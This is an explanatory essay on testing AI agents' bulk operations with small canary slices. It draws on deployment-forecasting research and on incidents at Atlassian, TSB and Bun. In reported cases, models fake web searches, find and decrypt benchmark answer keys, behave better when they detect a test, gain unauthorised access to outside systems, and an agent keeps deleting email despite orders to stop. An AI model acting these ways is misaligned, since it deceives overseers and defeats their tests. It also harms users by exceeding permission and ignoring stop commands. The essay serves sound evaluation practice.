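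An experiment at OpenAI gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost by testing on a substitute population. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often a new chat model would misbehave. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate after release. Forecasts from OpenAI's own recent conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with different users from 2023 and 2024, were less accurate but still useful, with an average error of a factor of 2.44.

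Hand-picked hard cases were also a poor guide to failure rates when Williams and colleagues tried prompts that OpenAI had collected because they had caused trouble before. When a kind of misbehaviour became much more or less common, these prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, compared with 92% for an even sample of real traffic.

A fresh sample of real traffic isn't always worth the trouble, though. Overall, assuming no change from the previous model worked about as well. The sample did better mainly where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. By the same logic, a company that ran the same operation with the same agent last month may learn little from a new production slice, and a slice is most useful after a change of model, instruction or data.

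### What makes a canary representative

Google expects some defects to reach production however good the tests are, because test environments aren't identical to production and tests probably don't cover every scenario. According to its guide, artificial requests can exercise most of a program's code but not the many states a live system can be in. Invented customers can likewise take the agent through every step of a merge, but they probably won't include someone who is halfway through returning a parcel, with an unpaid invoice and an open complaint.

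Even a canary on real traffic can be unrepresentative. Google lists four things to get right, and they apply to bulk operations roughly like this:

| Google's requirement | Customer records | Recipients of a mailing | Code repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and duration | Enough records to cover the common kinds, and enough time for billing and delivery systems to use them | Enough time for bounces, replies and complaints to arrive | Enough time for automatic tests and code review to finish |
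| Traffic volume | Records that staff and customers use during the canary | Addresses that people read | Repositories that developers are working on |
| Time of day | Working hours, when staff edit the same records | The hour at which the full mailing will go out | A weekday, when the build servers are busy |
| Metrics | Wrong corrections, failed deliveries, billing errors | Wrong recipients, complaints, unsubscriptions | Broken builds, changes that developers reverse |

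For batch work, Google says a canary should last at least as long as one unit of work takes to process. For a customer record, that arguably means waiting until another system has used the new address, not just until the agent has saved it. If invoices go out monthly, the company could run the slice a few days beforehand, since running it just afterwards would mean waiting four weeks.

A slice's traffic volume is different from its size. Two hundred records that nobody opens are a decent-sized slice with no traffic. Google also notes that a system needs less traffic if its requests are all alike, so a canary for domestic addresses can be smaller than one for addresses in 40 countries.

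Time of day matters because some defects appear only under heavy load. An agent that corrects records at 3 a.m. on a Sunday won't collide with staff who are editing the same records. The choice of week may matter too. Williams and colleagues tracked several kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of a typical kind varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. Changes that OpenAI made to the models' instructions while they were in use may explain part of this.

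Google recommends choosing perhaps a dozen metrics at most and preferring those that reflect problems users would notice. It also warns against comparing a system before and after a change, since so much else changes over time. With a production slice, you can instead compare the customers in it with customers whose records haven't been changed. The unchanged records can't show whether a merge was right, but deliveries to those customers show how many fail in an ordinary week. Invented customers can't be used for this because they receive no deliveries. If 3% of deliveries to customers in the slice fail and 1% of deliveries to everyone else do, the new addresses may be at fault, though with 200 customers that is a difference of only about four deliveries.

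Google admits that these requirements can conflict. The most important metrics are often the slowest, and while the company waits for them, staff keep editing the remaining items.

### Matching the run as well as the records

A slice can contain the right records and still mislead if the agent works on them under different conditions than in the full run. Williams and colleagues found that some OpenAI models used their web browser as a calculator while acting as if they had done a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

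To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations again in the test setup. Most of the largest errors came from differences between that setup and production, not from the choice of conversations. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from the production version. They have since fixed it.

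The slice should therefore use the same model version, word-for-word instruction, tools and permissions as the full operation. If an engineer runs the slice from an administrator's account, the test won't reveal that the agent's own account can't save changes to shared records. If the search tool returns 50 results in the slice and ten in the full run, the agent may find duplicates in the slice that it later misses. People who design tests of AI models have come to a similar view. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a series of attempts to give a model under test the instructions and tools of a real product. Its own method goes further and runs the model inside the product's software.

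Session length and the number of agents are easier to overlook. An agent on its 2,000th record has many more earlier records in its context than one on its tenth. When many agents work at once, two of them may edit the same customer's record, or together they may exceed the database's limit on changes per minute.

Several agents working together can also go wrong in more ways than one working alone. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A summary of that post, *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, reports that the model reached answers in unintended ways on 0.87% of problems when several agents worked together and on 0.24% when one worked alone. That is about 11 and 3 problems out of 1,266,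 so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A slice of 200 records can't reproduce a session of 50,000, but the company can run the full operation in sessions as short as those in the slice. Suppose ten agents work at once, and each starts a fresh session after 20 records. The slice is then one round of the operation, and the other 49,800 records take 249 more rounds with the same settings. Short sessions don't help with the clusters of linked records that Han and colleagues studied, because those clusters grow in the database rather than in the agent's session.

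### Agents that recognise a test

Ordinary software seldom behaves differently because it is in a test, but an AI agent may if it can tell that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness", and newer models generally have more of it.

In 2025, the usual evidence that a model had recognised a test was a remark that it seemed to be in one. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made such remarks in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. But a model can notice a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined distinguished tests from real use in their internal activity.

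*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could sort 746 records of conversations and agents' work into tests and real use. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The models were asked to make this distinction, so the results don't show whether they would think about it unprompted.

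Artificial tests are especially easy to spot. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the traditional tests that Williams and colleagues gave it as tests, but it classified only about 5% of real conversations that way. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py.

Anthropic's latest system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, suggest that a model's awareness of being tested often affects what it does. For Claude Mythos 5.2, a review of the model's internal activity linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three slightly older models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the system card doesn't give the size or direction of the effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation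 awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Other experiments tested whether models behave better when they think they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The post calls the result tentative, and it covers a single task. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when they removed thoughts about being tested, and less often when they inserted them. Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and saw only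 modest increases in some kinds of bad behaviour, according to a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

These results suggest that a test makes an agent look better than it is, but a test can also make an agent look worse. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. A company that tells its agent "this is only a test" should make sure that the test tenant can't reach real customers.

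None of these studies tested an agent correcting records in a test tenant, so applying them to canary slices is an inference. The inference is more convincing for some failures than for others. An agent that suspects a test might be less inclined to skip difficult records and report them as finished, but the suspicion probably wouldn't help it decide whether two people named J. Martin are the same customer.

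*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's suspicion of being tested that comes from the task and suspicion that comes from the environment. If a real customer record contains the name "Asdf Asdf", the agent may suspect a test, but the slice is still representative because the agent will meet the same record in the full run and suspect the same thing. A database address containing "sandbox" makes the slice less representative, because the agent will see it only there.

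The company can also measure the effect on its own work. It could copy 200 customer records into a test tenant, run the agent there, and then do a dry run on the same records in the production system. If the proposed changes differ more between the two systems than between repeat runs in the same system, the test tenant is affecting the agent. Without such a comparison, the company should limit what it concludes from a test tenant, as *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends for tests of AI models in general. It could reasonably conclude that the agent can obey a legal hold, but not that it will get 1% of customers' records wrong in production.

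### When is a cheaper slice worth it?

Someone who accepts all of this might still prefer a low-stakes slice because its mistakes cost much less. A rough calculation with invented prices shows when they would be right.

Suppose the agent gets 5% of records wrong, whether they are internal or customers', so a 200-record slice contains ten errors. If an error costs $5 in an internal record and $400 in a customer's record, those ten errors cost $50 in an internal slice and $4,000 in a production slice, so starting with internal records saves $3,950.

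Suppose also that the operation has another fault, which will hit 500 customers if the slice misses it. At $400 each, that would cost $200,000. Let Δ be the amount by which using internal records raises the chance of missing this fault. The saving is worth it only if

$$\Delta < \frac{4000-50}{200000} \approx 2\%$$

Two percentage points is a small margin. The 500 customers are 1% of the frame, so a random production slice has a 13% chance of missing all of them. If the fault is half as common among internal records, an internal slice has a 37% chance of missing it, which is about 23 points higher. To keep the increase under two points, the fault would have to affect at least 0.93% of internal records, close to the 1% in the frame.

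The break-even point depends on the assumptions, though not always in the way one might expect:

| Change to the example | Largest rise at which the internal slice is worth it |
|---|---|
| None | 2 points |
| Each customer error costs $4,000 instead of $400 | 2 points |
| Staff notice the fault halfway through the run | 4 points |
| There is only a one in ten chance that the fault exists | 20 points |
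| The fault would hit 50 customers instead of 500 | 20 points |

Treating customer errors as more serious hardly changes whether the company should start with customer records or internal ones, because the harm from the production slice and the harm from a missed fault rise by the same factor. Missing a fault that affects 500 customer records is also worse if those records are more valuable. This weakens the common argument that the company should start with internal records because customer records are too valuable to risk.

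In the last row, the internal slice is the better choice. If a fault affects only 50 customers, a random production slice would miss it 82% of the time, so switching to internal records can raise the chance of missing it by at most 18 points, which is less than 20. Putting real customers at risk makes sense only if the slice has a good chance of finding a fault.

Some failures are too rare for a slice of this size to catch reliably. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Anthropic caught the model working around broken permission checks, among other things, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If an agent did this on one record in 10,000, a slice of 200 would have about a 2% chance of including a case, and the full run would include about five. The company running the operation would have to keep monitoring after the canary to catch them.

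### Using real records without harming customers

The calculation doesn't justify the errors to the ten customers whose records the agent gets wrong. Some of them may suffer harm that $400 doesn't repair, and they didn't agree to go first. The best answer to this objection is that the company can often start with a dry run on the production data.

Google describes a similar method for software, which it calls traffic teeing. Engineers copy real requests to the new version and discard its responses, while the old version keeps serving users. Like a run on a copy of the data, a dry run can cover far more than 200 records at almost no risk to customers, as long as people have time to check the proposals.

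Changes should be blocked in the agent's tools and not just in its instruction. An instruction to propose changes without making them works only if the agent obeys it, and the agent also learns from it that nothing will happen yet. If the tools accept each change and return their usual responses but log the change instead of applying it, the agent can work from the same instruction as in the full run.

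Making such tools convincing takes some effort. Williams and colleagues had one model imitate the responses of software tools for another, then asked a third to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. At first, the third model mistook the simulated session for the real one 12% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, after the researchers gave the imitator the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to live services. A company with read-only access to its own customer database already has most of what it needs to make simulated tools convincing.

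Even a good dry run can't show several things:

- whether the database will accept the changes, or reject some because of a permission or a format rule
- what the billing and delivery systems will do with the new data
- how customers will react, for instance by replying to an email or complaining about it
- how the agent's earlier changes affect its later decisions

The last gap is serious for merging, because in a simple dry run no merge takes effect and the clusters never grow. The company can close it by keeping the agent's changes in a temporary layer on top of the database, so that the agent sees its own earlier changes when it looks up a record.

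A dry run can also have side effects. Google warns that copied traffic can influence the live system if the test system shares its cache. An agent that only reads customer records might still update their "last viewed" dates or use up the daily quota for an address-checking service.

The next step is to make real changes that staff can reverse. Instead of merging two records, the agent can link them and mark them as probable duplicates. It can archive a record instead of deleting it, hold an email in the outbox for an hour, or propose a code change without merging it. This tests the agent's decision and the database's response on real items. The irreversible step still needs its own test, since linking two records won't show what merging them does to their order histories.

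When the company takes that step, it can start with very few records. Google recommends a small first stage because nobody knows how the new version will behave, and suggests looking there for the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests. With ten customer records and the same 5% failure rate, the expected cost is $200 instead of $4,000. Ten records have a 97% chance of revealing a fault that affects 30% of records, but only about a 10% chance of revealing one that affects 1%. A clean result is therefore a good reason to try a larger slice, but not to run the agent on all of the other 49,990 records.

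## Whether success on an easy slice predicts the rest

People who start with low-stakes items and people who start with production items agree that a bad first slice is a reason to stop, but they disagree about whether a good one predicts how the rest will go. If the agent handles 200 test accounts correctly, those who start with low-stakes items take it as a good sign for the 50,000 customer records, while those who start with production items take it as evidence only about test accounts.

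The evidence comes from two cases with AI agents, two accidents with ordinary software, a set of 111 field trials and the deployment records of one large company. The accidents became known because something went wrong, so they can show how a good start misleads people but not how often it does.

### A small inbox and a large one

Summer Yue works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so (quoted in Willison, 2026), but it began deleting mail anyway. Yue sent four messages from her phone in about three minutes, three of them telling it to stop, and it kept going until she ran to the computer and shut it down.

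Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same routine had worked for weeks in a small inbox Yue used for trials. Yue blamed the failure on compaction. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so when a session nears that limit, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary. By Yue's account, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction to wait was lost as a result.

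If that is right, a longer trial would not have helped. An agent with room for 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) starts compaction after about 400 emails if each email uses 500 tokens. If each check of a 100-email test inbox begins a new session, compaction never starts, however long the trial lasts.

Yue's instruction in effect asked for a dry run, but nothing in the mail tool enforced it. A company faces the same risk if it tells an agent at the start of a session not to touch records under legal hold. The rule may work perfectly on 200 records, but when the agent processes the other 49,800 in a single session, the software may leave the rule out when it summarises earlier instructions.

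This is one incident, described by the person it happened to. The screenshots show the agent's delete commands and the messages it ignored, but the diagnosis of compaction is Yue's own, and confirming it would require repeating the run with compaction off. News reports also differ on the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) describes a near miss. The real inbox may have differed from the test inbox in other ways. Still, one case is enough to show that weeks of success on a small set can precede a serious failure on a large one.

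### Three files and 1,448 files

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines in 1,448 files, and the work took 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he began with three files. For each one, an agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections.

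Anthropic (2026), which owns Bun, describes the trial a little differently in a guide to large code migrations. One agent translated the three files using a rulebook that Sumner had prepared with Claude. A second translated them as an experienced Rust engineer would, and a third turned the differences into new rules. By this account, the trial caught two critical issues that would have caused many problems across all 1,448 files. Anthropic does not say what the issues were. It recommends throwing away the files from such a trial, because the purpose is to improve the rules.

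Neither account explains how Sumner chose the three files. If he took them at random, they had an 88% chance of including a fault that affected half of all files, but only a 27% chance of including one that affected a tenth. The two issues were therefore probably common, unless he picked files he expected to be difficult.

The full run went wrong after about two minutes. The agents were sharing one folder, managed by the version-control program Git. One agent ran a command that sets aside all uncommitted changes in the folder, including other agents' work. Another ran the command that restores such changes, and then an agent ran a command that discards them. Sumner banned these commands and restarted the work, later dividing it among four copies of the folder with 16 agents in each.

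A trial on three files gives agents little opportunity to interfere with one another. With n agents in the same folder, n(n−1)/2 pairs can collide, which is 3 pairs for 3 agents and 120 for 16. Sumner doesn't say whether the agents in the trial worked at the same time. If they took turns, no pair could have collided.

Other problems appeared only when the files were combined. Sumner had divided the code into separate units, called crates, and parts of the program depended on each other in circles across them, which Rust's compiler does not allow. An agent translating one file cannot see a circular dependency that runs through several others. Fixing these dependencies revealed about 16,000 more errors.

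The complete test suite made more than a million checks on each of the main operating systems and still missed some faults. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation and broke after it, and says the team has fixed them all. In one, an agent had left a placeholder value of 64 where the original program used 2,048, which cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects. Another affected the version that users receive but not the one that developers use for debugging. Rust removes certain checks from the users' version, and one of those checks contained a necessary step.

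The Bun case supports both sides. The trial on three files exposed two faults that would have spread through the whole project, but it didn't show how dozens of agents would behave together. The collision did little harm because Sumner could change the instruction and start again. Both accounts come from the company that sells the agent, and neither compares this project with one that skipped the trial.

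Anthropic's guide describes another approach that avoids predicting from a slice. Mike Krieger, who co-leads a product group at the company, used agents to translate a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript. He ran the whole migration, revised the rules, discarded the output and ran it again, keeping only the third version. Like a full run on a copy of the customer records, this exposes faults caused by scale and parallel work as well as faults in the rules.

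### Thirty correct deletions, then 883 wrong ones

In April 2022 Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, accidentally deleted 883 customer sites. A site holds all the Atlassian products a customer uses. The company had meant to delete only an outdated app from each site. According to Atlassian's review (2022), 775 customers lost access, some for up to 14 days.

Before the accident, engineers ran the script in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. They then ran it in production on 30 sites, where it removed the app and had no other effects.

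For the first 30 sites, the engineers used a list of app IDs. The team that requested the deletion and the team that carried it out then misunderstood each other, and the list for the third run contained site IDs instead. Atlassian's deletion interface accepted either kind of ID without a warning and deleted whatever it referred to. The staging test could not have revealed the mistake, because the IDs didn't exist there. Colleagues had reviewed how the script called the interface but did not check the IDs.

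The successful run on 30 sites was a production slice. It used real customers, the real system and the same procedure, so it met most of the conditions that supporters of production slices set. But the sites did not come from the frame for the next run. The run's success showed that the script worked when given correct numbers, but not whether the numbers on the new list were correct.

Running the script on one site from the final list would have revealed the fault, because every entry was wrong. The script deleted sites one at a time, averaging about 38 a minute. It had deleted roughly 300 when the first customer complained, eight minutes after it started. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions went through a standard procedure. The company began its major-incident process 16 minutes after the script finished.

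The list also included some of Atlassian's own sites, around 180 according to its first estimate. If the script had started with one of those and then paused for a check, the company could have found the mistake before it harmed a customer. This is a good argument for a low-stakes slice, as long as the slice comes from the list the full run will use. Testing 30 real customers from an older list was riskier and less informative.

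No AI agent took part, but the explanation doesn't depend on who ran the script. The cause is also clearer than in Yue's case, since Atlassian could compare the two lists. An agent could easily repeat the mistake with the 50,000 customer records. Staff might test it on 200 records from Monday's export, then give it Thursday's export, in which someone has changed a filter or replaced customer numbers with account numbers. Freezing the frame before drawing the slice prevents this only if the agent then works from the frozen file.

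### Services that worked one at a time

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer system in April 2018. The *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the bank's regulators, explains why TSB expected the move to work and how it failed.

Before its main move, TSB transferred some services to the new system in stages, including cash machines, card payments, mortgages and the mobile app, according to IT Europa. The main move took place over one weekend and was irreversible. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed almost immediately, along with technology in the branches. The problems affected all 550 branches, and up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some for weeks.

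The early stages were easier than the main move in that their failures were fairly confined. After the main move, several channels failed together. Customers who couldn't get through one way tried another, and worried customers checked their accounts, which pushed traffic above what some channels were designed to handle. A bank can't observe that by moving one service at a time.

Some of the early stages also caused outages or slow recoveries that broke the service levels in TSB's contracts. The regulator found that TSB did not examine these problems closely enough and reassured itself that the system would have matured by the main move. People ignored a warning here, and a more representative slice would not necessarily have changed that.

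The new system ran on two data centres working together so that one could take over if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both together, but in the weeks before the move its technical staff accepted a proposal to test only one. After the move, errors in how the two centres were set up caused customers' online and mobile sessions to fail. According to the regulator, the original test might have identified some of these errors. Computer Weekly reports that the law firm Slaughter and May also criticised the test events for covering too small a part of the platform.

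TSB's transfer of customer data succeeded. If the bank had moved 200 customers first and compared their records in the old and new systems, it might have found every balance and address correct. The failure was that millions of people couldn't reach those records at the same time. A company that judges a canary slice only by reading the corrected records would miss the same kind of failure. Its agent might correct every address and still slow the database so much that staff can't take orders.

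An official investigation with access to internal documents is better evidence than one user's account. But the regulator names many causes, including an overambitious timetable and poor oversight of suppliers, and doesn't estimate how much harm a better trial would have prevented. It and a second regulator fined TSB a total of £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England.

TSB's stages divided the work by service, not by customer. An agent's work can be divided the same way, by having it correct every address first and merge duplicates later. This limits the kinds of mistake possible at each stage. But the first stage isn't a sample of the second, because an agent that is good at correcting postcodes may be bad at telling apart two people named J. Martin.

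### Early sites that were unusually good

Even without a hidden fault, the first places to try something may be better suited to it than the rest. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, measured this in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million American households. Opower, a company working with electricity suppliers, posted reports to households that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to save. Households at each site were randomly assigned to receive the reports or not, so each trial gave a reliable estimate of the savings there.

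Allcott used detailed data from the first 10 sites, with about 508,000 households, to predict the average saving at the next 101 sites. Both prediction methods adjusted for known differences between households, such as whether they had electric heating.

| | Average saving at the next 101 sites |
|---|---|
| Predicted by a linear model | 1.92% |
| Predicted by reweighting the early households | 1.67% |
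| Actual | 1.26% |

One prediction was about a half too high and the other about a third too high. With data from so many households, chance alone would almost never produce errors this large. The adjustments helped little. The average saving at the first 10 sites was about 1.7%, and the linear model raised its prediction because more of the homes at later sites had electric heating, which was associated with larger savings at the early sites.

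Allcott traced the difference to several causes. Suppliers often started with customers who used a lot of electricity and so had more to save. Each group of customers a supplier added saved on average 0.09 percentage points less than its previous group. Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas tended to join earlier, and their customers responded more strongly. Investor-owned suppliers mostly joined later and achieved smaller savings.

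Choosing heavy users first was deliberate, but the differences between early and late suppliers seem to have been largely accidental, since neither Opower nor the suppliers had much idea at the beginning where the reports would work best. A company can therefore choose an easy slice without meaning to. For example, if it asks customers to volunteer for the first round of an AI agent's corrections, the volunteers may be people who keep their details up to date, and their records will be easier to correct.

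Weighting the results may not solve this problem. Volunteers or dormant customers are not a random sample of any stratum, so weighting corrects only for the features the company has measured. In Allcott's data, measured features of the suppliers explained just under a third of the decline between earlier and later sites.

Choosing sites at random would have worked better. Given how much the savings varied, the average of 10 random sites would typically have been within about 0.14 percentage points of the average for all 111. When sites were added in the order they joined, the prediction did not approach the accuracy of a random selection until all but the last 10 to 30 were included.

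This is the best evidence here that early results can mislead systematically, because it includes every trial in the programme up to a certain date, not just the disappointing ones. It is also the furthest from bulk operations, since electricity savings depend on people's behaviour, while an agent's error rate depends on the records and the instruction. The size of the gap at Opower is therefore weak evidence of its size for an agent. The direction of the gap can also differ. Allcott notes that organisations willing to try something new may already have similar programmes, which would leave less for a new one to achieve and make early results look worse than later ones.

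Relying on an easy slice can have more serious consequences than a poor forecast. Allcott describes two large trials in the 1990s of an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck. Only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates could take part. The trials found the operation fairly effective, and its use nearly doubled, but a later study found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials.

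### What Meta catches early

The best evidence for trusting a small start comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook. In *Conveyor*, Grubic, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied more than 30,000 of the company's deployment pipelines, which automatically build, test and release software. A typical cautious deployment updates 1% of the copies of a program, checks for problems such as crashes and errors, then moves on to 10% and finally 100%.

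About 5.4% of deployments fail. Most of those failures come to light in the early phases, with little or no effect on production. Of the deployments that finish, developers later reverse or patch only 0.92%. These figures are for ordinary services, and the results for other kinds of software vary a good deal:

| Kind of software | Deployments that fail | Finished deployments later reversed or patched | Share of troubled deployments stopped before they finish |
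|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary services | 5.4% | 0.92% | 86% |
| Largest services | 6.2% | 3.14% | 68% |
| Machine-learning models | 14.3% | 0.012% | Over 99% |
| Other software | 1.1% | 0.12% | 90% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other two. Out of 1,000 deployments of ordinary services, 54 fail and 946 finish, and developers later reverse or patch about 9 of the 946. So Meta's process stops 54 of the 63 that run into trouble. The true share may be higher, because developers sometimes reverse a deployment for reasons other than a fault, or lower, because some of the 54 may have been sound deployments that failed for unrelated reasons, such as faulty machines.

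Grubic and colleagues found that when a multi-phase deployment fails, it fails either very early or very late. Some bugs, such as a slight slowdown, become visible only when the new version runs at large scale. The paper calls these the most challenging problem in software deployment and recommends updating an entire region (a group of data centres) partway through, instead of leaving every region incomplete until the last phase.

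At Meta, the largest services make up only 0.45% of the pipelines but use 80% of the computing capacity. Their early phases seem to predict the later ones less reliably, and their automated checks raise more false alarms. In 41% of their deployments, a person continued after the checks reported a problem, compared with 11.5% for ordinary services.

Meta's results are better evidence about small slices than about easy ones. Copies of the same program are usually very similar, so the first 1% is a fair guide to the other 99% in most respects apart from scale. Customer records vary far more. Meta does sometimes start with easier items. It updates its largest service first on machines that serve employees, then on those that serve 2% of public traffic, and then on the rest. It can also try a new version of shared software on its less important machine-learning models first. But the published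 failure rates don't separate these deployments from the others, so they can't show whether an employee-first phase catches as many faults as a random 1% would.

The results still suggest that a limited start has some value. Across tens of thousands of pipelines, most faults that caused a failure showed up before the update had gone far. A company testing a new instruction can reasonably expect a small slice to expose many of the instruction's worst mistakes, even if the records in the slice are not perfectly representative.

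### Which faults carry over

A slice can reveal a fault only if the conditions that trigger the fault are present. If no record in the slice can trigger it, as happened in the test inbox and in Atlassian's run on 30 sites, making the slice larger doesn't help.

Systematic faults found in an easy slice will also appear in the rest, because they come from the instruction, the rules or the tools and affect most records of every kind. If the instruction tells the agent to put the surname first when the database expects it last, the mistake will be as clear in the records of invented customers as in those of real ones. The two issues in Bun's trial were probably systematic, and presumably so are many of the failures that Meta catches in its first phases.

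Four other kinds of fault depend on something that an easy slice often lacks:

| The fault depends on | Example | What a small test would need |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yue's inbox, Bun's limit on file names | A session or data set as large as the real one |
| History | False matches in clusters that grow as the agent merges records | Records that already contain the results of earlier merges |
| Parallel work | Bun's agents undoing one another's changes | As many agents at once as in the full run, sharing the same resources |
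| The input list | Atlassian's site numbers | At least one item from the final list |

The evidence varies in strength. Atlassian's explanation is the best supported, and Sumner saw the agents collide. The example for history comes from an experiment by Han and colleagues, not from a bulk operation. For size, Yue's diagnosis is plausible but untested, while the limit in Bun follows from arithmetic.

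A company can test all four without risking valuable customers. It can run 16 agents at once in a test tenant, fill a session with invented emails until compaction starts, and build large clusters in a copy of the database. It can also test the list safely if the list contains some of the company's own accounts. Low-value items are a poor test mainly when the test is also short, small and tidy.

A failure rate measured on an easy slice is harder to apply to the rest of the operation than an individual fault found there. Allcott's results suggest that neither testing many easy cases nor adjusting for known differences between the slice and the rest reliably corrects the rate.

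Success on an easy slice should therefore lower the estimated chance of some faults but not others. For example, before testing, the company might estimate a 30% chance of a systematic fault and an independent 20% chance of a fault that appears only in long sessions, for a 44% chance of at least one. After 200 easy records in short sessions with no errors, the chance of a systematic fault is almost zero, but the chance of a long-session fault is still 20%. Another 2,000 such records wouldn't change that 20%, whereas one long session in a test tenant could lower it.

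## Using several slices in order

A batch of easy records and a long session in a test tenant rule out different faults, so a company worried about both kinds can run both. People who favour a sequence of slices think much of the disagreement between the four positions comes from expecting one slice to reveal every fault. They choose each slice to test what the previous one could not, and they usually start where mistakes would do the least harm. Large software companies have released new versions in roughly this way for years.

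### Microsoft's five rings

Microsoft calls the groups in its sequence rings. A new version goes to one ring, runs there for a while, and moves to the next if nothing goes wrong. One of the company's major teams uses five:

| Ring | Users | Data centre | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Internal users with a high tolerance for risk and bugs | US West Central | Find most of the bugs that affect users |
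| 1 | Customers who use a breadth of the product | A small one | Cover areas that the team doesn't test extensively |
| 2 | Public accounts, ideally free ones that use diverse features | A medium or large one | Find problems of scale |
| 3 | Large internal accounts and European customers | An internal one and a European one | Find problems of scale in internal accounts, and international problems |
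| 4 | Everyone else | All of them | Reach the remaining parts of the service |

Each ring adds something the earlier ones lacked. Microsoft's employees may find most of the bugs, but they probably don't use every part of the product, so ring 1 adds customers who use more of it. Those customers are in a small data centre, where a fault that appears only under heavy load could go unnoticed until ring 2.

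Microsoft's large internal accounts come in ring 3, after the free public ones, presumably because many employees depend on them. A company that plans to start with "internal records" should likewise check which of those records it can risk damaging.

Microsoft considers 24 hours in a ring enough for most hidden bugs to appear, if those hours include the busiest part of the day. A fix for the most severe kind of bug, however, may go straight to the affected part of the service, and a fix for the next most severe kind has to pass through only ring 0 first.

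### Amazon's waves and Azure's early regions

Amazon Web Services (AWS) releases changes in waves of geographical regions. Its engineer Clare Liguori explains the order in an article that AWS (2021) included in comments to NIST, the American standards agency. The first wave is a region with few requests, which limits the harm if the change is bad. The second is a busy region, where customers are very likely to use all the new code. In a sample plan, the third wave covers three regions, the fourth covers up to 12, and the last covers the rest.

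The first two waves match the two sides of the argument about where to start. According to Liguori, they also build the most confidence in a change, so later waves can be larger and follow more quickly. A typical change waits at least 12 hours after the first wave and two to four hours after each later one. It may also have to wait for a set number of events, such as 100 requests to a particular function, because a night without errors is weak evidence if nobody used the changed code. A company correcting customer addresses could wait until it has sent 20 parcels to the corrected addresses.

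Microsoft tries to get both benefits from one slice in its cloud service, Azure. It sends changes first to two early regions, which host some of its own services, several from other companies and a small number of invited customers. It invites these customers so that the regions are used much like the public ones. The two regions also differ in layout and hold copies of each other's data, which lets engineers test that copying. The change then goes to a pilot phase, which is still small but has more kinds of hardware, before it spreads to other regions.

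For the customer records, the company could likewise invite a few customers with shared accounts or foreign addresses to go first alongside its employees. These customers would have agreed to the risk, and their records would include cases that the employees' records lack.

Neither company reports how many faults each step catches or whether a different order would catch more. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, come closer with data from LinkedIn. They took 484 past experiments with new features and simulated giving each feature to 1%, then 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users. An algorithm halted 9% of the experiments at the 1% step, 3% at 5%, 4% at 10% and 13% at 25%.

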